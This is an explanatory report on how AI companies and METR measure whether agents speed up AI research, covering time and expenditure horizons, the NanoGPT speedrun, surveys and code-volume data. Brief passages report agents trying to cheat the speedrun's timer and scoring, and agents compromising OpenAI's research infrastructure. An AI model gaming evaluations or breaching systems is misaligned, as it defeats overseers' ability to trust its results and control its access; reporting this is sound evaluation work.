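METR's tasks are less messy than most research. They come with complete instructions and a result that a computer can check, while much real work involves other people and goals that are hard to score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

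How much such a drop reduces the delegable share depends on how hard the unusable results are to repair. In the conversion example, if half of the results that passed automatic checks were unusable and the team had to redo them, no task would be reliable enough to delegate at either horizon. If people could repair them in a few minutes, the delegable share would hardly change. METR's earlier studies of agents' code found some problems that were trivial to fix and others that were fundamental.

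METR's November tests include two kinds of work that depend mostly on judgment. Models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the evaluations they designed useful. The models also graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Newsroom America notes that developers have improved models at coding and mathematics by training them on problems with checkable answers. This training is harder when success takes a long time to confirm, as with a new research direction. A longer horizon on checkable tasks may therefore add little to the share of planning work that a company can delegate.

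The human times are another source of error, because a newcomer needs time to understand a project that an experienced researcher already knows. If a job takes METR's contractor 16 hours and the researcher eight, she saves at most eight hours by delegating it. The agent's horizon is therefore eight hours when measured in her time. The delegable share in the example then falls from 45% to 25%, and the saving falls from 10.6 hours to 1.6. The correction would be smaller for a project that is new to everyone at the company, because the researcher would also start with little background.

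### Splitting long projects

An agent with a short horizon could still do most of a long project if people can divide it into short tasks. In the example, the agent with the 16-hour horizon isn't reliable enough for a 16-hour project. If a researcher splits the project into eight two-hour tasks and checks each one, she saves about five hours. But if planning the tasks and combining the results takes more than five hours, she is better off doing the project by hand.

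She can't skip the checks between pieces. The agent succeeds at 89% of two-hour tasks, so if failures are independent, it gets all eight pieces right only 39% of the time. That is worse than its 50% chance of completing a single 16-hour task.

METR counts a task as long only if it can't easily be divided, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks. The typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

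Anthropic argues that most AI progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. This could mean that research consists mostly of short tasks that current agents can do. But it also resembles METR's example of work that nobody can divide in advance, because researchers don't know what will break until they try. Counting each repair as a separate task gives a much larger delegable share than counting the whole project as one task.

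### Which tasks researchers delegate

Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and their choices affect an agent's measured success rate. Suppose a team has 100 tasks of similar length, and its agent succeeds at 70% of the 40 routine tasks and 10% of the 60 unusual ones. If the team delegates everything, the agent's success rate is 34%. If the team learns to delegate only the routine tasks, the rate rises to 70% even though the agent hasn't improved. People may also give a better agent harder tasks, which can keep its success rate flat while it takes on more of the work.

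The Rundown AI cautions that better choices about what to delegate may explain part of the rise, because OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October. The rise is therefore weaker evidence that the models improved, though better choices still benefit the company. When a team chooses well, an average success rate can understate how much is worth delegating. In the conversion example, the team gives up on 16-hour tasks because the agent completes only half of them. If the agent always succeeds at a third of those tasks, as GPT-5 did near its horizon, and the team can recognize that third before starting, it saves another 4.2 hours out of 100. However, the developers in METR's 2025 trial were poor judges of where AI would save time.

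### When a model decides what succeeded

Companies have too many agent sessions for people to grade them all, so OpenAI and Anthropic use AI to judge success. A judge that counts some failures as successes inflates the success rate most when agents fail often. If the true rate is 40% and the judge accepts a quarter of the failures, the reported rate is 55%. If the true rate is 90% and the judge accepts the same share of failures, the reported rate is 92.5%. This inflation shrinks as agents improve, so the reported rate rises more slowly than the true one.

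Anthropic requires that the agent clearly succeeded without needing correction from the user. This standard is fairly demanding, but a session without corrections can still contain a mistake nobody has noticed yet.

OpenAI's September analysis leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 50 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 20 clearly failed and 30 were uncertain, the reported success rate would be 71%, while the true rate could be from 50% to 80%. The uncertain tasks may also be the hardest to check, and delegating hard-to-check tasks saves a researcher the least time.

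## Tests in which agents do AI research on their own

Grading is easier when a research problem comes with a score, such as how long a program takes to train a model. Evaluators can then give an agent and a person the same problem and the same amount of time or money, and compare their scores.

*RE-Bench* (2024), by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, took this approach with machine learning engineering problems. METR released the benchmark with data from 71 attempts by human experts. Agents did better than the experts on small budgets and worse on large ones. *PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether agents can reproduce machine learning papers, showed the same pattern. A comparison at a single budget can therefore favor either agents or experts, depending on the budget chosen.

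### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed measuring an agent's expenditure horizon on a problem, which is the budget that would buy the same improvement from the agent as from human researchers. The agent gives better value than people only on budgets smaller than this. The time horizon depends only on whether an agent passes or fails each task, while the expenditure horizon uses the size of the improvement and can include the cost of experiments.

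METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. From May 2024 to April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The model is tiny by AI companies' standards, but some of the methods are useful elsewhere. One contributor invented Muon for the speedrun. It is a way of adjusting a model's weights during training, and many others have since adopted it.

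To estimate what these improvements cost, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. The six took about 142 hours and together produced a 9.8% speedup, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a Claude model estimate the hours spent on every record from the code and the discussion around it, which gave 10 hours per 1%. The model's estimates were too low for the six records METR could check, and correcting for this raised the figure to about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

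The actual time per record may be higher. One contributor had also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over his 18 records, that is about 28 hours each, which would more than double the interview average of 24 hours per record.

### Six agent runs

METR then had six models try to beat a March 2026 record, a training time of about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days and use 32 chips at once. In most runs, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost, and the agents probably ran more of them than they needed. METR kept the timer and scoring code out of their reach because agents had tried to cheat on earlier versions of the test.

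All the models seemed to make progress, but some of it was luck. Measured times vary slightly between runs of the same code, so an agent that tries many variants and keeps the fastest will tend to keep lucky ones. Suppose the times have a standard deviation of 0.3%. If an agent times 650 variants once each, the best will look about 0.9% faster even if none of them is an improvement. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced about that many variants in its run.

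METR therefore reran every solution that had appeared to set a new best, at least 40 times each. The gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. The table shows the two strongest.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup after re-measurement | About 1.5% | About 1% |
| Share of the speedup worth merging | About 60% | About 50% |
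| Horizon if a 1% gain costs people $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| Horizon if it costs $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| Horizon if it costs $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. If human work costs $1,000 for each 1%, people overtake the agents almost immediately, but if it costs $10,000, the same runs look about four times as valuable as they do at METR's estimate.

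The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the two strongest agents' ideas and judged about 70% of them good enough to merge, but these accounted for only 50% to 60% of the speedup. Counting only those ideas, the gains were about 0.9% for Opus 4.8 and 0.5% for GPT-5.5.

The maintainer's favorite change was GPT-5.5's overhaul of the code that feeds data to the chips, which the agent devised by studying the timings in its own logs. Another GPT-5.5 change stopped updating part of the network once the model was very close to the target accuracy. The maintainer would have rejected it because it was fitted too closely to that target. Most of the agents' work was adjusting settings ("mostly fiddling with knobs", as the maintainer put it), which would be less useful for other models.

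### Why a second run adds little

Even if an agent beats a person when each has a budget of $1,000, ten runs of the agent may not beat a person with $10,000. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains why by comparing the agent to a robot that helps people pick apples. The robot can reach only the low branches. Once it has cleared them, a second robot of the same kind has nothing left to pick, but a second person can still reach the higher apples.

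Suppose people can find any number of 1% improvements to an algorithm, at $2,500 each. An agent can find only four of them, but for $750 each. With $3,000, the agent finds all four, while people would get an improvement of only about 1.2%. People catch up at $10,000, which is the agent's expenditure horizon. Running the agent again from the original code yields the same four improvements, and running it on the improved code yields none. With $20,000, people would therefore find eight improvements, twice as many as the agent.

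The company does best by paying the agent $3,000 for its four improvements and then going back to paying people. It saves $7,000, because people would have charged $10,000 for the same four. METR considers this saving somewhat better than the expenditure horizon as a guide to an agent's economic value, but harder to estimate.

The apple-picking model also predicts that agents will do worse on code that other agents have already improved. The March record included at least one AI-generated improvement, so METR may have measured shorter horizons than it would have on purely human work. Starting from older code could instead make horizons look too long, because a model may have seen later solutions in its training data. In some earlier runs that started from a November 2024 record, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to apply improvements that people had made after that date. METR did not use those runs as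 evidence.

### Anthropic's training-speed test

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

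This task is similar to the NanoGPT speedrun, where the best agent managed 1.5%. Much of the difference in results probably comes from the starting code. Dozens of people had already spent two years improving the speedrun's code and had made large gains while it was easy to improve. Before 2025, when they were mostly borrowing known techniques, a 1% speedup cost about $200 in labor instead of $2,500. Anthropic cautions that its result depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and that 52x is not a real-world training speedup.

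The comparison with a person also needs care, because Anthropic's human figure covers at most one working day, and since *RE-Bench*, agents have tended to beat people on short time budgets. A fourfold speedup is two doublings and a 52-fold speedup is 5.7, so if every doubling took the same effort, a person would reach 52x in 11 to 23 hours. Later doublings are usually harder, so it would probably take longer, and some people might never get there.

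### A research project on supervising stronger models

Anthropic also asked a team of Claude agents to work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score measures how much of the gap a method closes between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If these were 60% and 80% accuracy, a method that reached 70% would close half the gap.

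Two researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents, which worked in parallel and shared their findings, recovered 97% in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for the speedrun, two 40-hour weeks of human work would cost $12,000. The agents therefore outperformed the researchers at a budget well above the agents' horizons on NanoGPT, although the researchers were working on a new problem and might have caught up given another month.

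The agents came up with their own hypotheses and designed every experiment, which is much more than adjusting settings. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. This matters for the AI R&D progress multiplier because a method that works only on small test models doesn't improve the company's next model.

### Choosing the next step

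Anthropic's next-step test comes closer to measuring research judgment. The company took 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude Code in early 2026. At each one, the researcher went in an unhelpful direction and only later corrected it. Anthropic showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The judge rated Mythos Preview's idea as better 64% of the time.

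This was an easy test, because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If a researcher chose badly a quarter of the time and well otherwise, the model's suggestion would be better 31% of the time. Following the model every time would slow her down, but she could still benefit from hearing its suggestions if she could tell which idea was better.

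The judge may also have favored the models on the 129 selected moments. It had information showing that the researcher's idea had led to a detour, but nobody had tried the model's idea, so any problems with it would have been harder to see.

### Results from late 2026

Agents have since improved at problems with a clear score. METR now evaluates new models on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of the contest. In its November 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR considered the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, partly because of its strong result on this speedrun. The horizons from July are therefore probably too short for the newest models. METR still thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI R&D. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

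More open-ended research has given agents more trouble. In June 2026, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model completed some that no public model had completed. But on a separate research task with fewer instructions, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

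The 38 tasks were too easy to show the limit of what Mythos 5 could do. When METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an employee. METR supplemented this with its own tests, including Sunlight, in which an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report. As agents become too capable for the tests that outsiders can build, judgments about their research ability depend more on what the companies disclose.

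Two evaluations from Epoch AI also suggest that agents can't yet replace researchers. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, answers no, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two in the title, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI studies AI rather than building frontier models, so Hong's result is only indirect evidence about research at AI companies.

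### What agents alone add to the multiplier

The speedrun data allow a rough estimate of how much agents working alone would speed up one small area of research. METR's figures imply that people put about 1,300 hours into the speedrun between January 2025 and April 2026, or about 260 hours a quarter. The part of Opus 4.8's speedup that was worth merging is equivalent to about 14 hours of human work. If a new model contributed that much every quarter, progress would be about 5% faster, a multiplier of 1.05. Counting the whole speedup would raise the multiplier to 1.09.

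These numbers assume that new models keep arriving and that each can find improvements the last one missed. In the apple-picking model, a single generation of agents gives a one-time gain, and progress then returns to the human pace. At an AI company, a shortage of experiment compute could reduce the gain further. The speedrun's contributors were short of ideas rather than compute, and the two METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips.

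Other problems could give much higher multipliers. Anthropic's training-speed test suggests that agents are very good value on code that has had little work done on it, and a fast-growing company probably has plenty of such code. If an agent remained better value than people however much the company spent, it would have no expenditure horizon. METR notes that doing this across all of frontier AI research would count as automated AI R&D by many definitions.

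A multiplier estimated from agent-only tests is closer to a minimum for the problems the tests cover, because a company can let agents work alone where that is cheaper and leave the rest to people. It may be too high for research without a clear score, where an agent can't easily check its own progress.

It also leaves out most of what people and AI can do together. One speedrun contributor spent about 25 hours on a record that made training 0.7% faster. He spent about 20 of those hours exploring ideas, most of which failed, and most of the rest tuning. If an agent had cut his time to 10 hours by running the experiments and doing the tuning under his direction, he would have been 2.5 times as fast. This would be true even if the agent could never have found the idea alone and had an expenditure horizon of zero.

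Working with AI doesn't always help people, as METR's 2025 trial with developers showed. METR's November pilot with a fine-tuning script had people and AI work together on a problem much like the speedrun, but only to compare two models.

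## What researchers and engineers report about their own gains

The simplest way to find out how much AI helps people in their ordinary work is to ask them. Surveys are cheap, and a company can run them on models it hasn't released. But respondents have to compare the work they did with AI to what they would have done without it, and the developers in METR's 2025 trial got that comparison wrong. That trial is the only study METR knows of that both asked people to estimate an effect and measured the same effect for those people. Published surveys generally report larger gains than experiments do, but most of the experiments used older tools, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is exaggeration.

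### METR's survey of technical workers

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people in technical jobs, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 people who had founded or managed companies or teams. On average, respondents had been programming for 12 years but had used coding agents for only seven months. METR found them through GitHub, university directories, social media and its own staff's contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, so the sample may overrepresent people with strong views about AI.

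METR asked one question about speed and three about value, and even someone who answered accurately would give different numbers. Suppose an engineer's work last month was worth twice what she could have produced without AI, and a team's pace rises with the square root of its size.

| Question, paraphrased | Correct answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How much longer would last month's tasks have taken without AI? | 3 times | Some were tasks she took on only because AI made them quick |
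| How many months would equally valuable work have taken without AI? | 2 | She would have skipped those tasks and done more important ones |
| What fraction of the value would she have delivered without AI? | ½ | This is the previous question turned upside down |
| How many copies of her, without AI, would replace her? | 4 | Copies get in each other's way |

The median speed uplift was 3x, while the median value uplift was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the question. METR had expected speed uplift to be higher than value uplift, but was surprised that the gap wasn't larger. Answers to the value questions were less consistent with each other. Answers about months and fractions should have matched but differed noticeably, and answers about copies weren't clearly higher than answers about months.

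The median gain was 40% or 100% depending only on the wording. Under Greenblatt's exponents, a 40% gain among researchers at an AI company would make algorithmic progress 20% faster, and a 100% gain would make it 46% faster.

METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median answer was 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027. These answers aren't independent, because anyone who thinks the tools have improved will choose a lower number for the past and a higher one for the future. The March 2025 figure is close to the 1.25x that developers in METR's trial believed they were getting at about that time, when AI was slowing them down.

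METR's own staff reported lower value gains than any other group. METR weakly favors the explanation that they corrected their answers because they knew about the trial, but they may also have corrected too much. Their work may suit AI less well, or they may have less freedom to switch to tasks that suit it better. METR's (2026) analysis of coding agent transcripts suggests that AI does speed up some of their tasks a lot. An AI judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the work in 5,305 Claude Code sessions from seven staff members. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on each person's true uplift because they cover only the tasks people chose to do with Claude Code.

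Seven respondents put their value uplift at 10x or more on at least two of the three questions. METR looked at public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted the estimates of two others because their descriptions of what agents could do didn't match its own experience. One respondent seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, but METR thought this increased speed or quantity more than value. It had too little information to judge the last two.

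METR tried to check the answers against how much salary people would give up to keep AI tools. The median respondent would have given up 29% of a month's salary to keep them for that month, which is consistent with a substantial gain. But METR had Claude estimate the salaries, and some people offered more than their entire estimated pay. Employees are also poor judges of what the tools are worth, because most of the benefit goes to their employer.

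### Anthropic's surveys

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. They reported using Claude in 59% of their work, with an average productivity gain of 50%. They recalled using it in 28% of their work a year earlier, with a gain of 20%. Most respondents said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work, and some spent more time on certain tasks when they used Claude, partly because they had to clean up code they hadn't written and didn't fully understand.

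Without Claude, staff would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work, or about 16% of all their work. This extra work could account for much of the reported gain. If output rose from 100 units to 150, the extra work made up 24 of those units, and output would have risen by only 26% without it. The gain in value is closer to 50% if the extra work was as useful as the rest, and closer to 26% if it was nearly worthless.

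Answers were not anonymous, and employees who were especially interested in Claude may have been more likely to respond. Anthropic acknowledges both problems. It also reports that merged pull requests per engineer rose by 67% when its engineers adopted Claude Code. This roughly supports the survey, although a count of pull requests has the same problem with extra work.

Anthropic published later surveys in its system cards, which are reports about new models, and some of these surveys were very small. For Claude Opus 4.6, sixteen employees estimated productivity gains of 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. If only one person answered 700%, excluding that answer would lower the mean to about 115%.

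In one of two surveys in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked 18 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One said it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after another three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, because that had happened with the previous model.

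The 4x figure comes from the other survey, a Slack poll of 130 people in March 2026. The system card reports widely spread answers, with a geometric mean of about 4x compared with no AI. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported a median of about 4x and added that the true uplift was somewhat lower. In the same account, Anthropic called its eightfold rise in merged code "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain," as the news site The State of AI points out.

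Anthropic also found that its employees' first impressions of Mythos Preview were too favorable. In the early weeks, several people said the model had made a major research contribution on its own. The company looked into each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. Anthropic followed up only on positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that staff had underrated.

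### Greenblatt's objection

In his April 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt wrote that a researcher uplift of 4x at Anthropic was very unlikely. He guessed that the uplift was about 1.55x overall and 1.75x for research engineering, and he believed that the estimates of Anthropic employees who had thought carefully about it were closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

If Greenblatt became convinced that the figure was 4x, he would expect AI to match human researchers at AI R&D in about two and a half years instead of five. Most of that change would come from concluding that AI was already more capable than he had realized, and a smaller part from expecting faster progress afterward.

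Employees could have answered honestly but reported something other than researcher uplift. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about how long their current tasks would take without AI. Suppose a researcher used to spend half her time coding and that σ, the elasticity of substitution between coding and her other work, is 0.5. If AI makes her coding 16 times faster, she now codes for eight hours of a 40-hour week. Without AI, that code would take 128 hours and her other work would take 32, so her current week's work would take four times as long, but her researcher uplift is only about 2.6.

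That is close to the 2.5 that Kwa later estimated from Anthropic's code output. For the figure to be as low as 1.55, employees must also have overestimated how much time AI saved them, or σ must be lower than 0.5.

Greenblatt mainly complained that outsiders couldn't work out any of this. Anthropic had not published the question or said how long people spent answering it. Anthropic wrote that it took the result seriously and that the figure fit its own experience, but didn't make clear whether it believed the gain was 4x. Outsiders also couldn't compare the claim with their own experience, because Mythos Preview was unreleased and seemed much better than any public model.

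He wanted Anthropic to publish the exact survey question and to disclose whether the survey was quick and low-effort. He also wanted the company and senior people such as Kaplan to give their own estimates for a precisely defined kind of uplift, with their reasons. Ideally, an outside organization would interview employees, managers and executives in the same way at every AI company.

Greenblatt would rather hear from employees who understand the different meanings of uplift and care about forecasting than from a representative sample. This would reduce confusion about the question. But those employees are also the most likely to have read other people's estimates, including his, so agreement among them would be weaker evidence than it seems.

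One reader of the Redwood Research essay objected that even researcher uplift is awkward to ask about. People who worked at several times their normal speed without AI would still write less code than people at normal speed with AI, because writing it by hand would still take a lot of time, and they would do more of other things instead. A respondent therefore has to compare two different mixes of work, which is harder than estimating how long a task would take. Another reader suggested that Greenblatt or the AI Futures Project write the survey for companies to use.

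Anthropic later published more about its Mythos survey in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which Greenblatt welcomed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that respondents saw a big difference between what Mythos could already do and what it would probably do within three months. They thought it would probably manage well-defined week-long tasks by then, but were almost evenly divided on ambiguous ones. Most didn't expect it to fully replace an entry-level employee.

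### What OpenAI's researchers say

In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that many of its staff felt that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but did not estimate by how much. Its November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, has a section on researchers' views. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would trade for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%.

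This question resembles METR's question about copies. If six people with agents would do as well as ten without them, the agents provide a parallel labor acceleration of 10/6, or 1.67x. If pace rises with the square root of headcount, researcher uplift is about 1.3x. With a parallel acceleration of 4x, a team could lose 75% of its people and do equally well.

The 1.3x estimate rests on assumptions about how people interpreted the question. They may have imagined losing their least productive colleagues, which would make the agents look more valuable than they are. They may also have named a trade they would be happy to make instead of the largest one they would accept, which would make the agents look less valuable. But the question makes people consider the team's work as a whole, so a few impressive tasks are less likely to dominate their answers.

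In interviews, OpenAI's researchers criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They said people came up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra, the model released in November. This suggests agents were starting to help with ideas as well as code. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

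Academic scientists report a similar difference between coding and other work. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied 1,819 scientists on a free ChatGPT plan for researchers and found that they followed up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests. A Chinese news report on the study, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), describes a survey of 251 of the scientists. They estimated that AI made them almost twice as fast at research tasks overall, and that without it coding would take nearly three times as long and coming up with ideas twice as long. About 45% said that time spent checking and correcting answers limited AI's value. All the scientists had signed up for an AI plan, and OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT, ran the study.

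### Sources of error

A survey question about working without AI could mean losing it tomorrow or never having had it. Some Anthropic employees worried in 2025 that they were losing the skills needed to write and review code. An engineer who has relied on agents for a year might need six hours for a task that would have taken her four if she had stayed in practice. If AI lets her do it in two, she can truthfully report that it would take her three times as long without AI. The AI R&D progress multiplier compares her company with one that never adopted AI for research, where an engineer who had kept her skills would take only twice as long. As people lose practice, the speedups they report could rise even if AI adds nothing more to progress.

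Enthusiasm for AI may also raise the gains people report. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, whom 许 quotes on the ChatGPT survey, argues that people judge their own productivity badly and that AI enthusiasts are especially bad at it. In METR's survey, people who used AI more reported larger gains. That could be bias, but people who get more out of AI also have good reason to use it more. Employees of AI companies are also rating their employer's product, which is another possible source of bias.

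Published numbers can bias answers up or down. An Anthropic employee who has heard that colleagues report 4x may hesitate to say 1.3x, while METR's staff may hesitate to say 4x because they remember the trial. If most of a company's staff start from the same number, surveying more of them will reduce the random error in the average but not this bias.

People can also overlook gains, especially those that go to someone else. OpenAI reports that several teams held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers took these problems to agents, and one team stopped holding sessions. A researcher who reports the time she saved by not waiting for help might leave out the time the support team saved.

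### Better survey designs

METR mainly recommends that AI companies define the central question carefully and ask about value instead of speed. It also suggests asking managers, or people who study productivity at the company, how much more valuable employees' work has become. These people are closer to decisions about whether spending on AI is worthwhile, and they may be less attached to a particular answer. A manager can also see when a team is producing more dashboards without getting more results. METR adds that the sample must be large enough and that its own survey should have been shorter, because many respondents found it tiring.

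It also proposes making the question about giving up AI less hypothetical by taking away some respondents' tools for a month. People would probably think harder about their answers if they could lose their agents as a result, and the company could compare the work of those who lost access with that of their colleagues. Employers could also say what they would accept in exchange for losing the tools, since they receive most of the benefit. Asking the same question about other useful software would show whether people give inflated answers about everything they rely on at work.

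METR wants to survey the same people repeatedly and to ask the same questions inside the major AI companies. Its respondents forecast a value uplift of 2.5x for March 2027. If they report a much higher or lower figure that month, METR will have some evidence of how well they judge the pace of change, but the size of the gain will still be self-reported.

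## What company records of code and agent use show

AI companies also keep records of how much code their staff merge, how long their agents run and how much their agent use would cost at public prices. These records don't depend on anyone's memory, but they measure only activity, so estimating researcher uplift from them requires assuming how much that activity is worth.

### Code volume at Anthropic

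By the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code that Anthropic's engineers each merged in a day had grown to eight times the 2024 level. For the third quarter, the company put the multiple at over 45 in a securities filing, which Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it. The table adds two earlier quarters from Kwa's note on the eightfold rise.

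| Quarter | Code per engineer compared with 2024 | Growth over the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 2.5x | – |
| Q1 2026 | 5.8x | 2.3x |
| Q2 2026 | 8x | 1.4x |
| Q3 2026 | Over 45x | 5.6x |

If code per engineer had continued to grow at the average rate seen between the end of 2025 and mid-2026, it would have reached about 14 times the 2024 level in the third quarter. The figure in the filing is more than three times that. Anthropic may have counted code or engineers differently there. For its earlier figures, it divided the amount of code by the number of people who had written any in the past twelve months, so the average would drop if salespeople started coding and rise if occasional contributors stopped.

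Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May and more than 90% in September. With 45 times as much code being merged as in 2024, a 10% human share would mean that people write 4.5 times as much themselves as they did then. That seems unlikely, since engineers now mostly direct and review Claude's work. For people to write no more than they did in 2024, Claude's share would have to be at least 98%. An increase from 90% to 98% would raise Claude's output from nine lines per human line to 49.

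The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of productivity. A Redwood Research post guessed that AI less than doubles engineers' productivity at a company where it writes 90% of the code, because it makes code of very little value easy to produce. One reader, who would be surprised by a gain of less than 4x, replied that developers at good companies are still responsible for the quality of what they merge. Counting lines can't resolve this disagreement because it doesn't measure the value of the code.

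### Agent use and experiments at OpenAI

In mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Until June, they had run for less total time than people worked. An agent running around the clock runs for three workdays a day, so an average of about one such agent per researcher is enough to reach this ratio. Running time also does not directly measure work done, because agents are often much faster than people on tasks they complete but spend some of their time on failed attempts.

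OpenAI values its researchers' agent use at the prices it charges customers. The August figures come from OpenAI's September account. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the October figures and the growth rates used here to calculate the September figures.

| Agent use per day | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | Over $600 | About $1,500 | $2,400 |
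| Researcher at the 90th percentile | Over $7,000 | About $11,000 | $23,000 |

The median quadrupled in about two months, which fits the trend Emberson estimated for Epoch AI in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The number of tokens had been growing almost as fast. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that OpenAI's median researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many.

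Spending can rise without more work being done. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have switched to more expensive models, and that changes to the models or the software around them can affect usage. If a researcher moves the same work to a model that costs twice as much, her recorded spending doubles.

METR valued skilled work on the NanoGPT speedrun at $150 an hour, or $1,200 for an eight-hour day. At that rate, the median researcher's agents cost half as much as the researcher in August and twice as much in October. At the 90th percentile they cost 19 times as much. OpenAI probably pays less than list price to run its own models, and individual researchers don't pay at all, so these ratios don't show that the agents are worth two extra researchers.

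OpenAI's staff seem to value agents at much less. In the survey where the median researcher would have traded 40% of the team's headcount to keep frontier agents, the median answer for how much compute they would trade was 30%. With Greenblatt's exponents, losing 30% of experiment compute would cancel out a 1.34x researcher uplift. That is close to the 1.3x implied by the headcount answer, although both answers are hypothetical and probably came from the same people.

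The number of experiments per active experimenter is a more direct measure of research progress than spending. In August 2026, it reached its highest level at OpenAI since the company began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI notes that the rise coincided with greater use of its coding agent, Codex, but also that its compute grew significantly. If compute tripled every year, a company would have about six times as much after those 19 months and could run many more experiments without any help from AI.

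A count of experiments also doesn't show what they are for. After agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure in July, the company paused some training for two weeks. From July 20 to August 6, most of the compute for reinforcement learning experiments on its Astra models went to runs that mainly tested safety and security improvements. These runs were useful but weren't meant to make the models more capable.

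### Kwa's inference from eight times as much code

Kwa's July 2026 estimate of researcher uplift starts from M, the factor by which code output grew. M depends on the coding speedup g and on how much time researchers now spend coding:

M = g × (coding time now / coding time before AI)

If researchers divide their time as productively as possible, the CES formula for uplift U leads to

M = g^σ × U^(1−σ)

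where σ is the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work. Kwa assumes that coding took half of researchers' time before AI. In the Cobb-Douglas case (σ = 1), it still does, so an eightfold rise in code means an eightfold coding speedup, and U is the square root of eight, or 2.83.

At σ = 0.5, extra code soon adds little value, so researchers shift time away from coding. They spend only 17% of their time on it and must code 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code, which gives an uplift of 2.75. At σ = 2, they spend 83% of their time coding and need a speedup of only 4.8 for the same output, which gives an uplift of 2.91. These uplifts are much closer together than those in the earlier example, where a tenfold coding speedup gave uplifts from 1.8 to 5.5, depending on σ. Kwa therefore prefers to start from code output rather than coding speed, since output already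 reflects how researchers chose to spend their time.

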